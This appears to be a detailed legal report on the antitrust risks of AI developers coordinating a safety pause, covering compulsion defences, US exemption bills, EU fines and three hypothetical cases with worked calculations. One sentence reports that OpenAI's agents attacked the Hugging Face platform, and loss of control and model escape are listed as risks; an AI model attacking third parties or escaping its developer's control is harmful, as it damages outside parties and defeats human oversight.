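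The two governments had designed the plan with the elements of compulsion in mind. The ministry issued a command, backed it with a sanction, and limited it to exports from Japan. It also set each company's share, so the carmakers did not need to negotiate shares with one another.

The claim of compulsion was weakest on sanctions, because the directives were administrative guidance and legal penalties would follow only if the ministry went on to require licences. Smith's letter could not stop a private plaintiff from arguing that this fell short of compulsion. No court is known to have ruled on the car restraint, which Japan kept in changing forms until 1994.

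The American government wanted the restraint, but the Japanese government ordered it, as the American defence requires. If the American government wanted Chinese developers to join a slowdown, it could do the same by asking the Chinese government to direct each of them in writing and having the Attorney General state his view in advance. Those directives would not protect American developers in the same slowdown, who would need a binding American rule.

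### What a convening government can offer

A binding order that requires firms to act together, with a stated penalty, gives them the best prospect of a defence abroad. It can satisfy the compulsion tests in American and, arguably, European law, and a South Korean court could take it into account. The convening government has to find a legal power for the order and publicly accept responsibility for it. It also has to write the order precisely, because the firms remain liable for whatever they settle among themselves. Leaving the details to the developers gives them more flexibility but less legal protection.

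A statute that requires coordination has the same advantages and is easier to prove, because courts that look for a conflict on the face of foreign law, as the Second Circuit did in the vitamin C case, can read the published text. A statute can also settle the firms' position under the convening country's own competition law. But legislatures are slow, and they would have to specify a restriction whose relevant thresholds may change within months.

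Domestic immunity is attractive to firms because they can accept it without being ordered to do anything. The closest existing American instrument is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, which lets the government sponsor "voluntary agreements" among competitors. The procedure is demanding:

1. The President, or an official to whom he has delegated the power, finds conditions that may directly threaten national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure.
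2. Officials develop the agreement with the firms in meetings that the government supervises and records.
3. The responsible official certifies that the agreement is necessary.
4. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), finds in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose.

Firms that keep to the agreement then have a defence to federal and state antitrust claims, but they must prove that they qualify. An agreement can last up to five years. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in August 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic.

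Administrations have mostly used section 708 to increase supplies, and none is known to have used it to slow an industry. A finding that unrestrained AI training threatened critical infrastructure could be disputed, but the statute's wording does not obviously exclude it. The greater obstacle is that the President would have to want the agreement, and Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. Firms that used the procedure would also weaken any plea of compulsion abroad, because an official record would describe their agreement as voluntary.

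The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures limited protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and members who notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing face single damages instead of triple damages. The Act does not cover an agreement that restricts members' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to protect confidential information. A joint laboratory that studied how to control advanced models could qualify, but a promise by its members to train fewer models would not. Holland & Knight, a law firm advising companies on pacing, describes the Act's protection as partial. The firm suggests that a court would treat companies that invested jointly in safety research but set their own development timelines very differently from companies that agreed on those timelines.

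A letter from the competition authority that might otherwise sue can be precise and quick to obtain. In the United States, a firm can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. During the pandemic, the two agencies promised to try to answer urgent requests within seven days. These letters do not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, although, according to Mondaq, courts may find agency guidance persuasive.

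In the European Union, firms could once notify an agreement to the European Commission and ask for an exemption under Article 101(3). Since May 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and prove it if challenged. The Commission may still declare by formal decision that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. Such a decision would be valuable because national courts may not contradict it, but the Commission is not known to have ever issued one. More often it gives informal guidance, such as the comfort letter it sent in April 2020 to an association of generic drug makers that wanted to coordinate supplies of scarce hospital medicines. Informal guidance does not bind national courts, and it would be less secure for a pause than for a plan to increase production.

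The last option is a rule that each firm obeys separately, such as a legal cap on the computing power used in a training run. As with China's labelling standard, developers could comply without an agreement, so they would not need a foreign court to recognise the order. But a national rule covers only the firms and facilities under that country's control, so it cannot bind the foreign rivals whose progress usually motivates an agreement. Two governments could each pass such a rule and coordinate through diplomats, without involving the companies.

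None of these routes binds a foreign court. The table shows what a firm could still expect from each of them.

| Route | Protection where it is granted | Effect in another country |
|---|---|---|
| Order requiring joint action, with a penalty | Good, if the government had legal power to give it | May satisfy the local test for compulsion; the local court decides |
| Statute requiring coordination | Strongest, if it clearly displaces competition law | As above, and easier to prove |
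| Domestic immunity | Defence for firms that met the conditions | No immunity; may support a lower fine in the EU |
| Letter from a competition authority | Little risk from that authority; customers can still sue | None, though firms can ask other authorities for their own letters |
| Article 101(3) clearance | Strong by formal decision, weak by informal guidance | None outside the EU |
| Rule that each firm obeys separately | No agreement to challenge | No agreement to challenge there either |

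A convening government that wanted several firms to pause worldwide would therefore need more than one legal measure. It could impose the core restriction through separate rules, limit any talks between the companies to technical matters, and ask the main foreign authorities for guidance on those talks. The American debate has mostly been about a single domestic exemption, which would be much simpler to obtain.

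### The American debate over an exemption

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed three steps, which carry different antitrust risks. The first is for each developer to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Any firm can do that alone, and Anthropic committed to it. The second is for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits. According to Holland & Knight, these could include limits on the computing power used for training, limits on the use of AI to improve AI, and agreed capability checkpoints, at which a model that showed a dangerous ability would have to pass safety tests before further development. The third step would extend coordination to other governments, including undemocratic ones.

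Amodei recognised that the second step raised legal problems. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and thought that officials would not need to take part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed a federal framework but did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption before starting work. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant evaluators and testing, which developers can arrange separately, but they conflict if he meant limits on training.

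The word "waiver" is misleading, because only Congress can create an exemption that binds private plaintiffs. Mondaq illustrates this with the FTC's January 2025 policy statement on workers' collective activity, in which the agency could interpret an existing exemption but not create a new one.

Current and former antitrust officials answered within days, and none of them supported an exemption.

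- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, thought that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the largest developers would use it to keep out competitors.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, saw enough room for safety cooperation under existing law. He offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a specific concern.
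- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing law could already deal with dangerous or untested products.
- Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under President Biden, argued that the firms did not need to coordinate to deliver safe products, and that the law did not forbid genuine safety collaboration anyway.

Their answers fit threat sharing and joint testing much better than a pacing agreement. Kanter's argument that the antitrust laws "don't prohibit that kind of work" is right for an exchange of attack signatures, but it is unclear how he would treat an agreed ceiling on training. Khan assumes that an agency or a court would stop a dangerous product in time. Amodei is concerned about models still inside the laboratory, where product safety law has had little role so far.

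Ferguson's objection is stronger, since a ceiling on computing power set by today's leaders would help them keep their lead. PYMNTS reports similar doubts among lawmakers and some smaller technology companies. Supporters could answer by letting a public body set the ceiling, since an exemption alone would not stop the firms from choosing one that suited them.

AI companies kept seeking legal protection. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that they had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations discussed in Amodei's essay.

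### Guidance from the agencies

Woodward said in September that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. The two federal antitrust agencies were already reviewing their general rules. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that they had withdrawn in 2024. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, responded by urging them to create safe harbours for work on AI safety and AI security.

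The institute said that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which remained in place after the withdrawal, does not adequately cover the information AI developers also want to exchange about jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other weaknesses in the models themselves. It also noted that at least one antitrust scholar saw a Sherman Act risk in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave other large technology companies early access to a powerful model so they could fix security flaws. Clearer guidance would help with such work.

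The safe harbours would probably do little to protect a pause. The institute endorses a proposal by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, to exclude naked agreements on output from them. A bare promise by rivals to train fewer or smaller models could easily fall into that category. A narrower agreement, to delay a release only until the developers had fixed a flaw they had found together, would have a better chance of protection.

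The U.S. Chamber of Commerce found the same preference for guidance over an exemption in its November survey of antitrust specialists. Most rejected an exemption, and several suggested business review letters or advisory opinions. One objected even to the idea that existing law could accommodate necessary safety cooperation, because agencies and courts would then have to weigh lost competition against safety, which the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids. That specialist wanted guidance, partly because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. Another preferred to regulate the developers directly. The agencies had apparently issued no guidance by 17 November, when the specialists were still asking for it.

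### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers had begun work on an exemption before Amodei's essay. The most relevant text is *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), which Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican in the House, drafted in June. Its exemption has two parts. The first lets companies exchange information and assistance in good faith about defined AI security risks. The second lets them coordinate by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, if they first notify the Attorney General and the FTC in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

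That wording would cover a pacing agreement. The listed risks include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these. But a company that relied on the exemption would face several difficulties:

1. The exemption is a defence, so the company must prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for the permitted purpose. "Exclusively" allows no more than an insubstantial part for other purposes, and a rival's email about the commercial benefits of a pause could be awkward.
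2. Either agency can end the immunity by determining that the companies are acting in bad faith or are unreasonably restricting competition, and can then ask a court to stop them.
3. The amendment covers only American antitrust law, so the companies would remain exposed in Brussels, Seoul and Beijing.

Oddly, the draft's warning that the exemption does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts applies only to the information-sharing part. A court would probably not read the delay part as permitting a price cartel, since that part covers only strategies for reducing risk. Whether it permits boycotts is less clear, because companies might argue that refusing to supply a developer that would not join was a way of limiting the use of AI.

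The Senate version is more cautious. On 23 July Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to the announcement from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), the bill would protect companies that share threat information and coordinate defensive measures, chiefly against Chinese theft and copying of American models. It also covers responses to a loss of control over an AI system, and developers might argue that slowing down together is such a response. But the announcement does not mention coordinated delay and describes the safe harbour as narrow. Google and several AI safety groups support the bill.

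A bill with the same purpose and date went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Policy Soup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). The senators also sought an exemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that they had at one point secured a narrow one.

Other proposals would make an exemption less necessary by imposing duties on each developer. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on the same day as the Banks–Schiff bill, would require developers of the largest models to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent verification, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Developers could meet all of these duties without consulting one another.

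Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of mass harm, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A developer that stopped because a judge ordered it to would be much better protected than one that stopped under an agreement with its rivals. However, the draft deals with one dangerous model at a time and would not slow the whole industry.

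The November elections changed the prospects of all these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Schiff's sponsorship suggests that some Democrats will still support protection for threat sharing. An exemption for coordinated delay looks harder to pass, because a Congress suspicious of the largest AI companies would have to let them agree on output.

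### The subscribers' lawsuit

A promise from the agencies would not be enough, because subscribers can sue too. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly.

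According to Fortune, the plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Eastman (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* that they also allege the coordination began to take shape months earlier. Evidence of private contacts from that period would make their case far stronger than one based on public posts.

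The plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) as precedent for treating an open invitation as an agreement. In that case, a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The distributors did so, and the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had discussed the plan with one another. The AI developers likewise knew what their rivals had been asked and how those rivals had replied.

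The distributors, however, had all changed their conduct in the same unusual way. The subscribers need to show that the four developers did something comparable after 12 September, and general approval of an essay may not be enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required complaints to allege facts suggesting an agreement, not just similar behaviour. OpenAI can also point out that it paused some training before the essay appeared, because its agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July.

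The developers' second likely defence is that they were petitioning the government. The plaintiffs anticipated this and made clear that they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The remaining dispute is over the statements in which the executives appeared to commit to slowing down. The developers would probably answer that those statements were part of the same petitioning. Altman's remark that the work could begin without an exemption makes that argument harder for OpenAI to make, although he may have been referring to steps OpenAI could take alone.

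The subscribers also have to prove a loss by showing that the models they paid for would have improved faster without the alleged agreement, and they must put a value on the difference. A slower release might have given some of them a safer or more reliable product. If the court treated the arrangement as a per se violation, the developers could not use that benefit to justify it, but they could still dispute the damages.

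Foreign sovereign compulsion does not arise in this case because no foreign government had ordered the four companies to slow down. They could not plead an American request either, because President Trump had rejected the executives' calls. He signed the White House Accord with them eleven days after the suit began. Only Congress could end the case from outside the litigation, by granting retrospective immunity like the one it gave the steel producers. Latta's amendment might not do so, because it requires companies to give notice before they coordinate a delay.

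The reported rulings so far concern procedure. SpaceXAI asked the court to separate the claims against it and tried to invoke arbitration, which would send subscribers' claims to a private arbitrator. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). No reported ruling has yet decided whether the four companies agreed on anything, or whether a pause to reduce danger would be illegal per se.

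## Three worked cases: whether the defence holds, and what failure costs

The three cases below are hypothetical, and so are their sales and damages figures. In each, rival AI developers hold back models after a government becomes involved, and someone in another country objects.

### Case A: a limit on releases agreed at the White House

Four American developers meet officials at the White House, and a presidential adviser asks them to slow down. Before leaving, the developers agree with one another to release nothing more capable than their current models for six months. The President praises them that evening, and no official mentions a penalty. A European company that builds software on these models complains, and the European Commission investigates.

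The officials only encouraged the limit. They cited no statute, and the developers chose its length themselves. If the developers claimed that the request carried a threat of export controls, they would need a record of an official making that threat.

The Commission could act even though Americans made the agreement in Washington. In the air freight judgments of February 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that the Commission may penalise foreign conduct if the firms implemented it in the EU or the European Economic Area (EEA), or if it was foreseeable that the conduct would have immediate and substantial effects there. The effects ground suits a pause better, because a decision to release nothing is hard to describe as something that firms implemented in Europe.

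The EU defence requires a law that left no room for competition, or irresistible pressure that the authorities imposed unilaterally. The developers can show neither, so the Commission would not have to decide whether an order from outside the Union can support the defence.

Developers would do no better by showing that the limit had little effect. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to restrict technical development, its first cartel fine on that ground alone. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains that the carmakers had agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges for AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, so the companies gained nothing by claiming that they had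 never carried out the agreement. A developer that joined the White House limit and released a model anyway would still have infringed Article 101.

The carmakers agreed to do less for the public than their technology allowed, whereas the AI developers would say that they were protecting the public. That difference matters for an exemption under Article 101(3), the developers' remaining argument. If that argument failed, the Commission would probably find an infringement but reduce the fine because officials had encouraged the agreement.

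The fact most likely to change this result would be a binding American order that set the joint limit itself, covered releases in Europe and penalised refusal. The developers would then have an arguable defence, but an uncertain one because Washington would be regulating the European market.

### The fine in Case A

Suppose that one of the four developers has €4 billion of relevant annual sales in the EEA.

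| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity and duration | €4 billion × 16% × 1 year | €640 million |
| Entry fee | €4 billion × 16% | €640 million |
| Basic amount | €640 million + €640 million | €1.28 billion |
| Reduction for official encouragement | 15% of €1.28 billion | −€192 million |
| Fine before the cap | | €1.088 billion |

The 15% is the rate the airlines received. The cap of 10% of worldwide turnover would lower this fine only if the developer's turnover was below €10.88 billion. If a parent company exercised decisive influence over the developer, the Commission may base the cap on the whole group's turnover.

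Using 16% is fairly lenient. The European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021) puts the usual proportion for cartels at 15% to 20%, and the law firm HFW gives the same range from its own experience. If the percentages for gravity and the entry fee were both 20%, the developer would owe €1.36 billion.

Counting six months as one year needs more justification. Under the Guidelines, periods of less than six months count as half a year, and periods between six months and a year count as a full year (Killick, 2006). The developers probably agreed on the limit some days before it began, which would make the infringement longer than six months. But the European Commission says that in practice it multiplies by the number of years and months. On that basis, the amount for gravity and duration would fall to about €320 million and the final fine to about €816 million.

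The fine does not halve, because the entry fee is the same however short the cartel was (Competition Policy International, 2021). The Commission adds this fee when firms fix prices, divide markets or limit output, and may add it in other cases. The developers would therefore argue that they had restricted only technical development, but that is hard to maintain when they agreed not to release products.

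They would have a better argument about the €4 billion sales figure. According to a guide by the law firm Skadden (2015), the Commission starts from a firm's EEA sales of the goods or services to which the infringement directly or indirectly relates. For the carmakers, the Commission counted only diesel cars fitted with the cleaning system. A developer could argue that the limit concerned only its most capable models. If these made up half its sales, the fine would be €544 million.

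Other adjustments could move the figure in either direction:

- Volkswagen and BMW received a further 20% off because no earlier cartel decision had rested solely on technical development. The same discount would be worth €256 million here, but the Commission has now used that ground once.
- The Commission raises fines for firms that led an infringement or retaliated against others to enforce it. Penalties for defectors, which might make a pause hold, could therefore make it more expensive.
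- Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel, and so avoided a fine of about €727 million. The leniency programme is meant for secret cartels, so it would offer little to firms that had announced their agreement at the White House.
- A developer that settled with the Commission would save 10%, or about €109 million.

Daimler's immunity from the fine gave it little protection against customers' claims for compensation. In Case A, such claims would also come on top of the fine.

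### Case B: a Chinese ministry forbids exports

A Chinese ministry writes to the country's three leading developers. It cites a statutory power over technology exports, defines a class of models by the computing power used to train them, and forbids the developers from supplying such models to anyone outside mainland China for a year. A developer that disobeys will lose its permission to operate. All three comply. American companies that pay for the developers' older models sue in federal court in New York, alleging a conspiracy to withhold the new ones.

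This is a command from a named issuer, backed by a legal power and a serious sanction. The Sherman Act could apply because the ban had a direct and foreseeable effect on American buyers. But the buyers must also show that the developers had an agreement, and each developer can explain its conduct by the letter it received, so the case might well fail for lack of one.

Suppose, however, that the developers met to decide how to measure computing power under the ministry's definition, and the judge treats that meeting as evidence of an agreement. The developers would then plead foreign sovereign compulsion. The table applies the defence's five requirements to the ministry's letter and to a variant in which the developers have only signed an industry association's pledge.

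| Requirement | Ministry's letter | Association's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Yes, in writing to each developer | No; a developer could decline to sign |
| Severe sanction | Loss of permission to operate | None, or loss of membership |
| Government acting as a government | Yes, by controlling exports | No act of government |
| Conduct possible inside China | Yes for models served from China; doubtful for models already running on American computers | The same |
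| Order covers the restraint | Yes, for the defined class of models | No order |

With the letter, the developers would probably win. The meeting about measurement is a weak point, but the buyers would have lost access to the new models even without the meeting, so they would struggle to show that it caused their loss. International comity would add little, because the ministry did not require the developers to agree with one another. The outcome would change if the buyers found a message in which the developers promised not to cut the prices of their older models during the ban. The ministry had not asked for that promise, and the buyers could then point to both an agreement and a loss it caused.

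If the firms can point only to the pledge, the defence fails at the start, even if the association has close ties to the ministry. The German carmakers were fined despite meeting in a working group under trade associations, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Breaks New Ground by Fining German Carmakers*. A New York judge might well hold the pledge per se illegal as a naked limit on output.

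In the pledge variant, a ministerial rule could protect the developers if it was in force before they signed and required the industry to negotiate a common limit. They could then argue comity, as the vitamin C manufacturers did.

### The damages in Case B

Suppose the developers lose over the pledge and the jury finds that American buyers overpaid by $200 million. One developer settled before trial for $50 million. Courts triple the damages before subtracting settlements, as the trial judge did in the vitamin C case, so the remaining two developers owe $600 million minus $50 million, or $550 million, plus the buyers' legal fees. Subtracting the settlement first would reduce the $550 million to $450 million.

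The two remaining developers owe the $550 million jointly, so the buyers may collect all of it from whichever has money or property in the United States. That developer cannot recover a share from the other, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal antitrust law gives a defendant no right to contribution from its fellow conspirators. The developer that settled paid a quarter of its share under an equal three-way split of the $600 million. This puts heavy pressure on defendants to settle early, even if they think their compulsion plea is good.

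### Why an overcharge is hard to prove for a delayed model

An overcharge is the difference between the price buyers paid and the price they would have paid without the agreement. The vitamin C buyers could compare prices per kilogram over time. Customers waiting for a model that was never released paid nothing for it, so they have no overcharge on it. They have to show that releasing the model would have lowered the price of something they did buy.

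Suppose that the American companies spent $1.2 billion on the defendants' older models during the year. An overcharge of $200 million means that they should have paid $1 billion, so the agreement raised prices by 20%. That is not an absurd figure. An OECD study of selected cartels, which the European Commission cites, put the median price increase at 15% to 20%. But the buyers' expert would have to reach it indirectly, by establishing:

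1. when each withheld model would have been ready, and whether it would have passed its developer's own safety tests;
2. what the developer would have charged for it;
3. how far the older models would then have fallen in price, given that customers could also buy from developers outside the agreement.

Prices for a given level of AI capability have tended to fall quickly, so they might fall throughout the pause too. The expert would have to show that they would have fallen faster without it. Subscription prices pose a different problem, because a developer may improve its product for years without changing the monthly fee. Customers then lose improvements in quality, and the expert has to estimate the monetary value of abilities that no customer has used.

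Some Chinese developers also let anyone download their models for free. If the withheld models would have been free, the buyers' loss is what they paid other suppliers instead. Federal courts disagree about whether cartel members owe damages for sales by firms outside the cartel.

In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the US Supreme Court allowed juries to make a reasonable estimate of damages where the defendant's own wrongdoing made an exact figure impossible. This helps buyers prove the amount of their loss, but they must first prove that they lost something, which is harder here. Buyers who cannot prove damages may still ask the judge for an injunction ending the pause, for which they need only show a threatened loss. An order to resume work might trouble a safety-minded developer more than paying damages would.

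The European Commission does not have to measure the harm, because it calculates fines from sales. The same pause could therefore lead to a fine above €1 billion from the Commission and no damages in a New York court.

### Case C: a joint protocol and a shared working group

Washington and Beijing announce a protocol in which each promises to "encourage" its leading developers to limit very large training runs. The protocol names no company and sets no penalty. Three American and three Chinese developers form a working group, which sets the size limit, exchanges training schedules and decides when work may resume. The European Commission opens a case, and American subscribers sue all six developers in California.

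The protocol is a promise between governments. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is not binding domestic law unless Congress has implemented it or it was meant to take effect by itself. An announcement by two presidents has less force than a treaty, and the arrangements the two governments actually made in September 2026 are weaker still. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats them as voluntary, non-binding confidence-building measures with no means of enforcement or verification.

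Some understandings between the two governments are unwritten. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side included this in a written statement after the talks. If the two leaders agreed on pacing in the same way, developers would have no text to show a judge.

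In Brussels, the state compulsion defence fails for all six developers because no rule bound them. Their working group weakens their position further. According to an Anthropic essay that Felstead quotes, a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Here the developers, rather than the governments, settled all three points.

A Chinese developer with hardly any European customers could still be liable for the whole arrangement. The Court of Justice of the EU held that an airline can be liable for cargo routes it does not fly if it contributed to the cartel's common aims and knew what the others were doing. The developer's small European sales would not necessarily keep its fine low. If an infringement extends beyond the EEA, the Guidelines let the Commission calculate each firm's share of sales in the wider area and apply that share to the participants'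 combined European sales.

In California, none of the six can plead foreign compulsion, because no foreign government gave them an order. Comity would help them little, since firms that were free to refuse faced no true conflict. The plaintiffs would also quote Trump, who according to VOA opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. His opposition makes it hard to argue that his administration left American firms no choice.

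All six would probably lose the compulsion defence in both places, although the subscribers would still have to prove damages. The result would change if each government turned the protocol into a domestic rule that fixed the ceiling and punished violations. In California, the Chinese developers could then plead a foreign command, and the American developers could plead a binding requirement of American law. In Brussels, both groups could at least argue that they had no choice.

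The working group could also have avoided much of the risk by doing less. When the Commission fined the carmakers, its competition department sent them a letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) listing joint work that it saw no reason to investigate. The carmakers could develop a shared software platform that each firm adapted for its own cars, set minimum quality requirements that left each free to go further, and discuss supply needs using anonymised, combined data. AI developers could similarly agree on a common test for dangerous capabilities and on minimum safeguards, and send their training schedules to a public body that published only totals. The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal decision, but it is a more useful model for a working group than the protocol.

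### Errors that sink the plea

Developers are most likely to lose a compulsion defence, or the credit for official encouragement, through mistakes of their own:

- They agree on more than the government ordered, such as a common restart date or a promise on prices.
- They call the arrangement voluntary. In its June essay, Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A plaintiff would set such a statement beside any later claim of compulsion.
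- They accept an order by telephone and do not ask for written confirmation the same day.
- They rely on a penalty that no official ever mentioned, or on one that officials never imposed on firms that disobeyed.
- They ask for the order or help to write it, which can count against them in both American and EU courts.
- They rely on an order addressed to someone else.
- They never ask whether they may keep serving customers in the country where they are later sued.
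- They use a lobbying committee to settle what they will do in the meantime. The European Commission accepted that the carmakers could prepare a joint position on future legislation, but only to influence the law and never to coordinate their conduct in the market.
- They carry on after the order expires or a competition authority warns them, as the French beef federations did.
- They let their government describe the arrangement differently to different audiences, as China appeared to do with its vitamin C exports.
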